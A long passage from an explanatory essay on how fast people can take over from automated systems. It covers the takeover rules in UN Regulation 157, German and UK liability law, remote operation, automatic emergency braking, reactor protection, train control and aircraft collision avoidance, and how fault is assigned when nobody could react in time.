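|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both; suspend films and other non-driving activities on its built-in displays; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
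| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, and turn on the hazard lights |
| During the manoeuvre | Slow to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared |
| After stopping | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until someone moves the car manually |

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, and a manufacturer may allow more. A rough estimate from the takeover experiments is that the slowest one in a hundred drivers would need at least 7.4 seconds, so ten should be enough for nearly everyone who is awake.

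A sleeping driver shows why the car has to cope alone for much longer than that. Suppose the driver falls asleep just after giving the last signs of being available. The car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for another 15 and then wait 10 after its takeover request:

30 s + 15 s + 10 s = 55 s

At 130 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels almost two kilometres before it begins to stop. This is acceptable only because the system must keep driving safely over that distance.

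### When the car must issue the request

For events that the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route, Regulation 157 works backwards from the event. The request must come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs:

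36.1 m/s × 10 s + (36.1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²) = 361 m + 163 m = 524 m

The car must therefore issue its request at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently.

Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings may be unexpected, so the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects them. At this speed, roadworks 200 metres ahead are only 5.5 seconds away, which is less than the full waiting period. The system may slow the car while it waits for the driver, and it must be able to stop for a blocked lane. Stopping with normal braking takes 163 metres, so the system has about one second to start braking.

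After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that the car cannot then meet all the other requirements, but the car must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a takeover request, the system may also switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has detected that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The force needed to override the steering must depend partly on the driver's attentiveness, so a startled driver is less likely to disable the system by jerking the wheel before looking at the road.

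If nobody takes over, the car has to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder, but a car that cannot change lanes will stop in its own lane. On a motorway, its occupants are then safe only if the drivers behind see the hazard lights in time. A driver approaching at 130 kilometres per hour who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 147 metres to stop.

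### When a collision is imminent

A takeover request comes too late to prevent a collision two seconds away, so Regulation 157 requires the car to act without waiting for the driver. The car must perform an emergency manoeuvre whenever avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared. It must brake as hard as necessary, up to its full capability, and may also swerve if that is at least as safe. Afterwards, it carries on driving unless the manoeuvre has brought it to a standstill.

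The regulation gives a formula for another vehicle that cuts in more slowly ahead. The car must avoid the collision if the time left when the other vehicle enters its lane is longer than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this is 1.18 seconds. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The car may therefore have as little as 1.9 seconds, less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and must still avoid the collision by itself.

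The driver can normally override the system at any time, but the car may limit this right in an emergency. It may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as steering into a car in the next lane.

The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view only if the car is travelling at no more than 60 kilometres per hour, the pedestrian is walking at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, and the impact would be near the middle of the car's front. At higher speeds, the car need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. Both the driver and the system might therefore be unable to prevent harm to a pedestrian on a motorway at night, and the main protection is the rule that bans pedestrians from such roads.

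### How Germany and the UK divide the duties

Regulation 157 governs the car. National law determines whether the person inside commits an offence by reacting after eight seconds, and German and UK law differ on this.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who activates an automated driving function is still legally the driver, even while the car drives itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. The system must request a takeover with sufficient time to spare, and the driver must then take over without delay. The driver must also take over without a request when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

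The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so because an authorised system is driving. The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for the response a "transition period". This period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act does not set a number of seconds.

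| Stage | Germany | United Kingdom, once the provisions are in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | The driver may look away but must stay ready, and must take over unasked in obvious cases | The user is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives |
| After a request | The driver must take over without delay | The user must take control by the end of the transition period and remains immune until then |
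| If nobody takes over | The person is still the driver and may have broken the duty to take over | The user generally loses the immunity when the period ends, while the car must still deal with the situation safely |
| After a takeover | The person has a driver's ordinary duties | The person has a driver's ordinary duties, but may be immune for the consequences of what the car did earlier |

Suppose the car issues a takeover request, allows ten seconds and breaks the speed limit after eight, while the user is still putting away a laptop. Under the British rules, the user is immune because the ten seconds have not ended. A German court would have to decide whether a driver who had not taken over after eight seconds was still acting "without delay". In German civil law, the phrase means without culpable delay, which leaves time to look at the road and find the wheel. But the German Act does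 not make the car's ten-second wait a grace period for the driver.

The German duty to notice obvious circumstances can also conflict with the permission to look away. A driver who is reading emails will probably hear other cars sounding their horns but may not see smoke drifting across the road. The more a court expects the driver to notice, the less free the driver is to look away. The British approach is clearer for the user, since the immunity does not depend on spotting a problem the car has missed. But the car must detect every situation in which it needs help, and if it fails to, nobody else has a legal duty to correct it.

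### The limits of the British immunity

Part 2 of the British Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), limits the immunity to offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of lights and signals. The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. This makes sense because a person who may have to drive in ten seconds has to be fit to do so.

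The immunity can continue after a takeover. If the car hands over control while it is heading too fast into a bend, the user may be unable to stop it from crossing the centre line. The user commits no offence if the act results from what the car did earlier and not also from the user's driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Without this rule, the user could become responsible for a dangerous situation the car had created because it handed over control at the last moment, as Uber's system did in Tempe.

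Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires anyone who relies on the immunity to show that they were a user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had expired. A driver cannot show this from memory if the dispute concerns a two-second interval, so the outcome may depend on the car's log. Regulation 157 requires a data storage system that makes it possible to determine how the driver and the system interacted. The user may therefore need access to those data to rely on the immunity.

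When the user is immune, responsibility for the driving passes to other bodies. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, explains that each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity that is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. The operator can take on duties that no passenger can perform.

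Before anyone can rely on these provisions, ministers must bring them into force and set the authorisation requirements in secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules made under the Act. Section 47, which contains the immunity, was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the published text marks section 51 as "prospective". In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

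The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes Great Britain's existing procedure for listing vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves. The procedure is based on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which deals with insurance, so a listing does not give the person in the driving seat the new immunity.

### Cars with nobody to take over

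On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The rules cover cars with and without a fallback driver. In cars with a fallback driver, the system must check that the driver is ready before handing over control and bring the car to a safe state if the driver doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT. In cars without one, no passenger has to respond.

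Approval did not bring the rules into force everywhere. One set is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States must adopt into their own law before it binds anyone. The other is a draft UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected within about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The draft was not yet in force in early December 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object, it will become binding at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or postpone it.

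Unlike Regulation 157, the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The co-chair of the drafting group explained this in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits systems that must handle far more than motorway lanes, but much then depends on how well the manufacturer tests its assumptions about people.

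The drafters disagreed about how much of this to specify. The European Commission recommended, in one proposal for the official guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs, that test users represent the people reasonably expected to use the system and not be limited to engineers. Another proposal removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size when testing the fallback response. Testing representative users guards against assuming that ordinary people react like experts, but a test of ten people would still reveal little about the reaction time of the slowest one in a hundred.

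Automated driving systems must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after they leave their operating limits, whether or not they have a fallback driver. Draft guidance suggested a lower standard for systems without one, and SAE proposed a correction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

The European Union acted before the UN, and manufacturers can already apply for approval of fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A March 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex added technical requirements for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself after everyone has got out.

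### The United States and China

American federal law regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states mostly decide who may drive them and under what conditions. Federal standards do not set a takeover period like the one in Regulation 157. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting these standards, many of which were written when every car had a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs.

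The federal government also collects reports of incidents on the road. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep requiring these reports for both automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance, after streamlining the requirements to focus on information critical to safety.

The global technical regulation could add substantive requirements, but only if the United States adopts them through its own procedure. The NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline but must give the UN body its reasons. The American car industry supported the regulation internationally while objecting to much of its wording. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments re* (2026) criticises a clause under which automated driving "shall not cause collisions", arguing that such an absolute rule ignores hidden obstacles, other people's unpredictable behaviour and the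 physics of stopping. The industry group preferred a prohibition on unreasonable risk.

The group is right that no car can stop instantly for a person who steps out from behind a van, but the clause prohibits only *causing* collisions, and the group acknowledges that the draft discusses how complicated causation can be. The group's stronger objection is that US law requires federal standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own compliance. A regulator can check whether a car waits ten seconds much more easily than whether it caused a collision.

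California first allowed companies to test cars without a driver inside in 2018. Each car had to be capable of driving without a person at the controls, and the company had to maintain a communication link between the car and a remote operator. Under a state law passed in 2024, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026 if such a car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Emergency services can also order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes, which may be fast enough to keep cars away from a fire but is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

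China has been preparing its own national regulation. At the January 2026 session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, its representative said the regulation was based on the UN's global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### What remote staff can do

A driverless car may still have a person watching through its cameras from a control centre. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this work by how the person and the car share information processing. In remote assistance, the car drives and a person helps when it is uncertain, for example by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes from a distance.

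Neither form is a good defence against a sudden hazard. Suppose a remote driver controls a car at 20 metres per second, the pictures and commands together take 0.3 seconds to travel, and the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds:

20 m/s × (1.5 s + 0.3 s) = 36 m

The car covers 36 metres before it begins to brake. Network delay accounts for 6 of them, so the car would still cover 30 metres if the connection had no delay. A remote assistant who is helping another car when the hazard appears would take longer to respond.

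The connection to a remote driver can also fail. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a remotely operated vehicle always needs an automatic fallback for this case, and that a connection too poor for remote driving counts as a system failure. If a company uses remote driving to take a car outside its normal operating limits and the connection fails, the car may have to stop by itself in conditions its own system was not designed to handle. Remote driving can therefore safely extend those limits only to conditions in which the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

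Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, added to the Road Traffic Act in 2021, require a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to steer or watch the vehicle continuously. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

The supervisor's most useful work may come after the car has stopped. A car that cannot pass an obstacle without crossing a solid line can wait while the supervisor checks the road and approves the detour. Passengers may also need help. Under the EU rules discussed in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer that makes a remote intervention operator part of its safety concept must give that operator a view of the passenger compartment and the vehicle's surroundings.

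How long a stopped car waits for help depends on staffing. Suppose one person assists 20 cars and each car needs a minute of help every hour. That person is busy 20 minutes of every hour, so if requests arrive at random, about one request in three has to wait. If a storm triples the requests, they fill the entire hour and the queue keeps growing.

Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and Waymo's driverless cars held up traffic at junctions. Waymo said its cars could cross such junctions by themselves but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and a surge of these requests had caused delays. A ratio of remote staff to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars meet the same problem at once. The first version of the UN's new rules will not settle what ratio is adequate, because the working group left remote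 assistance for later.

### Driver assistance, where the person must react at once

Many cars that steer themselves on a motorway are at level 2, so these takeover rules don't protect their drivers. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which perform only part of the driving. The driver remains responsible for watching the road and must correct the system immediately, even if it gives no warning.

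Level 2 and level 3 cars can feel almost the same to the driver. At 130 kilometres per hour, a level 3 system that reaches the end of its mapped route must give the driver ten seconds and then stop by itself, but if a level 2 system loses the lane in a bend, the driver must steer at once. Drivers of level 2 cars took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond in the experiments, and a car at this speed travels 77 metres in that time.

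A driver who mistakes an assistance system for an automated one may therefore look away when the driver is the only one watching the road. Under Regulation 157, when the driver switches off an automated lane keeping system, the car may not automatically switch to an assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It must also show that the automated system is off, so that a driver who has just taken over does not let go of the wheel again, thinking the car is still driving. The UK's 2024 Act addresses the same confusion by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so.

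## Where does the law already require machines to act without waiting for a person?

For some dangers, regulators have concluded that people are too slow or too unreliable, and have required equipment that responds first. In aviation, the equipment chooses the manoeuvre, but the pilots normally still carry it out. By contrast, a driver whose lane-keeping assistance fails in a bend has to react at once, possibly without warning.

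| Field | Trigger | Automatic action | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | A measurement such as pressure or reactor power crosses a preset limit | Shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling | Diagnose the fault and handle slower tasks |
| US railways | A train is about to pass a stop signal or exceed a speed limit | Applies the brakes | Drive the train |
| Cars | Sensors detect an imminent collision | Warns the driver, then brakes | Drive the car |
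| Airliners | Another aircraft is on course to come too close within seconds | Selects a climb or descent and announces it | Fly the manoeuvre |

### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor can overheat while operators are still working out which alarm matters. Criterion 20 of the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, part of US regulations since 1971, requires the protection system to start automatically. It must do so both to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable disturbances and to respond to accidents.

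In the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, the safety system acts when selected physical measurements reach preset values, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. Reactors commonly have four sensors for a critical measurement and shut down when the readings from any two cross the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. During a shutdown, control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core within seconds.

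The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered automating more of reactor operators' work. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the rough failure rates its staff assumed in 1982. Automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands. Trained operators would fail about once in 100 during the stressful first phase of an emergency, and about once in 1,000 with more time and less stress. The NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

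People can also override automatic protection that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cooling water was escaping through a stuck valve, and emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. US regulations now incorporate an engineering standard that requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started.

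### When a safety analysis may count on an operator

A reactor's safety analysis may assume that operators will act, but only if they have enough time. Engineers estimate this time by simulating the accident. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) used a computer model of a reactor to estimate how long operators have before the core is damaged.

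For the response time, engineers can use a voluntary standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum times that a design had to allow before it could rely on an operator. If the plant needed the action sooner, the designer had to automate it or change the design. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the times for a particular plant.

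Under British guidance for nuclear inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety systems should not need an operator for about the first 30 minutes. Inspectors can still consider earlier actions by operators.

An operator fighting the effects of a fire may have to leave the control room and close a valve by hand. Kolaczkowski (2007), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a report for the NRC, treats feasibility and reliability as separate questions. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time. To be reliable, it also needs spare time for problems that a drill leaves out, such as smoke or a slower crew:

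spare time = available time − (time to diagnose + time to act)

If the plant can tolerate the open valve for 30 minutes, and a crew needs 8 minutes to diagnose the problem and 10 to reach and close the valve, it has 12 minutes to spare. A crew that took 28 minutes would pass the feasibility test, but with a margin of only 2 minutes.

Under the nuclear approach, unlike in Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX, the designer must show that people can act fast enough, and if they can't, the machine must act. The NRC also reviews plant modifications that replace an automatic action with a manual one.

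These rules may change, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations to remove outdated requirements and increase flexibility (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The existing criteria apply until the agency adopts a final rule.

### Trains that brake for their drivers

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that text messages had distracted the commuter train's engineer (driver), who sent his last one 22 seconds before the collision. He never braked. The freight crew braked about two seconds before impact, when the trains were about 75 metres apart.

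Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act a month later, requiring positive train control on main lines with regular passenger services and on many freight lines that carry toxic chemicals. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorized entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

A computer on the train receives signals and speed limits by radio and compares them with the train's position and speed. It also continuously calculates the stopping distance. A freight train travelling at 22 metres per second (about 50 miles per hour) that slows by 0.2 metres per second squared needs:

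(22 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 0.2 m/s²) = 1,210 m

The engineer gets a warning before the train reaches that point. If the engineer does not slow the train enough, the system applies the brakes. The engineer could usually have stopped the train in time, so the system mainly protects against inattention and mistakes rather than slow reflexes.

The NTSB has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969, with over 300 deaths, that positive train control could have prevented. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as the safety benefits the agency could put a price on, but railways had to install it because Congress had ordered it.

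The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it, and the railways finished the work at the end of 2020. Before then, trains took curves far too fast on track where the system was not yet working, killing eight people in Philadelphia in 2015 and three near DuPont, Washington, in 2017.

Positive train control protects against dangers that the railway already has in its data. It does not detect a car stuck on a level crossing or a person on the track.

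### Automatic emergency braking

Cars have to detect dangers on their own. An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or both to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently.

A car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour (22.2 metres per second) needs 31 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting an obstacle, it must therefore start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach it. A driver who began to react at that moment and took 1.5 seconds would hit the obstacle before touching the brake.

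The United States and the European Union both have rules requiring automatic emergency braking, but only the EU rule already applies. The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, covers cars and light trucks. The EU rule comes from the General Safety Regulation of 2019, and UN Regulation 152 sets out the technical tests.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
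| When it applies to new cars | From September 2029; a proposal would postpone this to September 2031 | Since July 2024 for vehicles ahead and July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists |
| Test with a stationary car ahead | No contact from up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact from up to about 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, the car may still hit at up to 35 km/h |
| Switching it off | No control whose only purpose is to switch it off, with an exception for law enforcement | Allowed, but the system must switch back on the next time the car starts |

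Outside the tests, the American standard requires the car to brake automatically at up to 145 kilometres per hour for a vehicle ahead and 73 for a pedestrian, but does not require it to avoid every collision at those speeds.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It also cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that existing systems reduce front-to-rear crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Darkness is a particular concern because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

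American carmakers already fit most vehicles with automatic braking under a voluntary agreement from 2016. The agreement's standard is modest, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A car can qualify by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a test at 25, so it may still hit the target at 15. Many current systems do much better.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to relax the new standard by allowing low-speed contact and several attempts at each test, such as by requiring only five successes in seven runs. A car that avoids the target 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 different tests with one attempt at each. Under the five-in-seven rule, its chance rises to 93%. Carmakers therefore had reason to worry about unlucky runs, but a car on the road also gets only one chance to avoid a pedestrian. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024 and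 made only small technical changes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA proposed the two-year postponement on 24 November 2026. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it says that cars from the 2025 model year still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

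The agency had been more optimistic in 2024, when it pointed out that the share of cars avoiding a stationary target in every run at 70 kilometres per hour had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. But only one car in its 2023 tests had avoided contact at every speed and scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the postponement an "unnecessary delay". The group finds it confusing that the government is also speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

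### Braking for nothing

Automatic brakes can also cause a crash if they stop the car for no reason when another car is close behind. FMVSS 127 has two tests for this, one in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and one in which it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake noticeably in either.

Two tests cannot show how often a system will brake by mistake over years of driving. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2019 and had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, or roughly one for every 1.5 million miles. A system that braked by mistake once in 100,000 miles would do so about 15 times for every such crash. Most of these mistakes would harm nobody, but drivers might stop trusting the system. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and its dangers.

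A designer can reduce false braking by making the system wait for more certain sensor readings, but this leaves less distance for braking. At 80 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels 2.2 metres in each extra tenth of a second.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, including 15 on the ground. Congress responded in 1987 by requiring large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Other countries require similar equipment.

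TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude, and estimates the time until the aircraft are closest:

time = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 11 kilometres apart and closing at 450 metres per second have about 24 seconds before they meet. The collision-avoidance system TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The designers assume that the pilots will begin to respond within five seconds.

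The coordination fails if a pilot follows someone else's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended, but the other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed, and 71 people died in the collision. International procedures now tell pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

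TCAS does not issue resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb or descend, close to the ground, where a sudden descent could be fatal and many alerts would be false. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, DC, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory.

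Nobody can say exactly how many lives TCAS has saved, because many of the aircraft that received an advisory would have missed each other anyway. The record is clearer for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used in F-16 fighters since 2014. No civil aviation law requires this system, and airliners have systems that only warn about terrain.

The F-16 system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is almost unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and by the early 2020s it had saved about a dozen pilots. Pilots can override it at any time. Its designers ranked preventing a crash below avoiding harm and not obstructing the pilot, so it acts only when a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already.

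### What carries over to AI

A reactor's protection system, positive train control and TCAS mostly avoid the hardest task for an AI-controlled robot, recognising a danger in an unfamiliar scene. The reactor's sensors measure pressure, the railway transmits its signals to the train, and aircraft report their own altitude. A factory can copy this by giving workers tags that transmit their position, but restaurant guests and pedestrians will not be wearing them.

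Extra sensors also help an AI detector less than they help a reactor. Suppose a reactor has four pressure sensors, each of which misses a dangerous rise once in 100 times. If two must detect the rise for the reactor to shut down, protection fails only when at least three miss it, which happens about once in 250,000 times if the failures are independent. But four copies of the same AI detector, trained on the same images, may all overlook the same person in an unusual posture, so the failure rate could stay close to one in 100.

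Nuclear regulators have faced this problem with simpler equipment. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, both circuit breakers meant to shut down the reactor failed for the same reason, and operators shut it down by hand about half a minute later. A federal rule adopted the following year (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment, of a different design, that automatically starts emergency feedwater if the normal shutdown fails. For a robot, the equivalent might be a camera system backed up by a laser scanner, which does not have to recognise people.

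The existing systems also have a small number of responses that engineers can test in advance. A reactor inserts its control rods, although it still needs cooling afterwards. A train stops, and TCAS selects from a short list of vertical manoeuvres. A humanoid robot, by contrast, may have no response that is safe in every situation. A fixed response can be dangerous if it is triggered wrongly, as on the 737 MAX. A runtime monitor can enforce fixed limits on an AI controller, but it needs reliable measurements and a safe way to intervene.

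Automatic emergency braking is the closest precedent, because many systems use machine learning to detect hazards on open roads. FMVSS 127 can be applied to AI because it tests whether the car stops and does not require manufacturers to explain how their software recognises a pedestrian. However, a system that stops for a test dummy may still fail to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, as Uber's self-driving system did in Tempe.

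Emergency braking also backs up a driver, so even an imperfect system adds protection. Suppose a driver fails to brake once in every 10,000 times it is necessary, and the automatic system works 99% of the time. If the two fail independently, a crash happens once in every million times. Without the driver, the same system would fail once in every 100. A braking system that makes ordinary cars much safer can therefore be far too unreliable for a driverless one.

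The nuclear rule on operator times is easier to apply to AI-controlled machinery, because it depends on how fast people react and not on how the controller works. A robot maker could simulate how quickly each hazard develops and test how long ordinary operators take to respond. If operators are too slow to prevent a hazard, the maker would have to provide automatic protection or keep people out of reach.

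## Who is at fault when nobody had time to prevent the harm?

The nuclear rule on operator times applies before an accident, while the designer can still change the machine. Courts usually decide fault afterwards, and an injured person often has to prove negligence. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), this usually means showing an injury, a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link between the breach and the injury. That link is difficult to show when the harm came too fast for anyone to react.

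### A blind corner and 0.4 seconds

Suppose a driverless truck moves through a warehouse at 2.5 metres per second while a supervisor watches it on a screen. A visitor steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead. The truck detects her after a tenth of a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It still hits her at 2 metres per second, about 0.4 seconds after she appeared, and breaks her leg.

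The supervisor could not have prevented this. Even Sugimoto's subjects, who were waiting to press a stop button, took 0.53 seconds on average. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, writes that no theory of negligence assigns liability to someone who could not have prevented the harm by taking more care. The supervisor might still be at fault for an earlier failure. If the screen had shown the visitor walking towards the corner for five seconds, a careful supervisor might have noticed the danger then and stopped the truck.

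The company that runs the warehouse had months to prevent the accident. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck would have stopped 10 centimetres short of the visitor. American courts sometimes judge such a precaution with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose slowing down delays the truck by 2.7 seconds at each blind corner, and it passes 500 of them a day. The delay adds up to about 22 minutes a day. If an hour of the truck's time is worth $30 and it works 250 days a year, slowing down costs roughly $2,800 a year. If it also prevents one collision every 20 years, with an average loss of $200,000, it saves an average of $10,000 a year, so the company should have slowed the truck. The company's case would be even weaker if workers had reported near misses at the corner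 where the harm occurred.

A claimant has to identify a failure that caused the injury. If the company had one supervisor watching 20 trucks, that may have been careless, but a second supervisor could not have reacted in 0.4 seconds either. The claimant would therefore have to rely on the truck's speed, which did cause the injury, rather than on understaffing.

The manufacturer also made its choices long before the accident. It could have programmed the truck to slow down wherever shelves block its sensors' view. Stronger brakes are a less obvious solution, because the truck would have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop in time, which might throw off its load. If the manufacturer had told the company to set a lower speed and the company ignored this, more of the fault would lie with the company.

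Sometimes nobody is at fault, for instance if a visitor climbs over a barrier and drops in front of a slow truck. She then cannot recover damages for negligence. An injured employee may be better off, because workers' compensation usually pays regardless of fault. In the United States, however, it generally also prevents the employee from suing the employer.

### Why operators get the blame

Investigators who concentrate on the last second tend to blame the person nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* explains that she means the operator of a complex automated system bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone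 absorbs an impact to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where a control-room light misled the operators about a stuck valve. Htin similarly argues that if a law requires a person to do something people cannot reliably do, merely operating the system can put that person in breach of duty.

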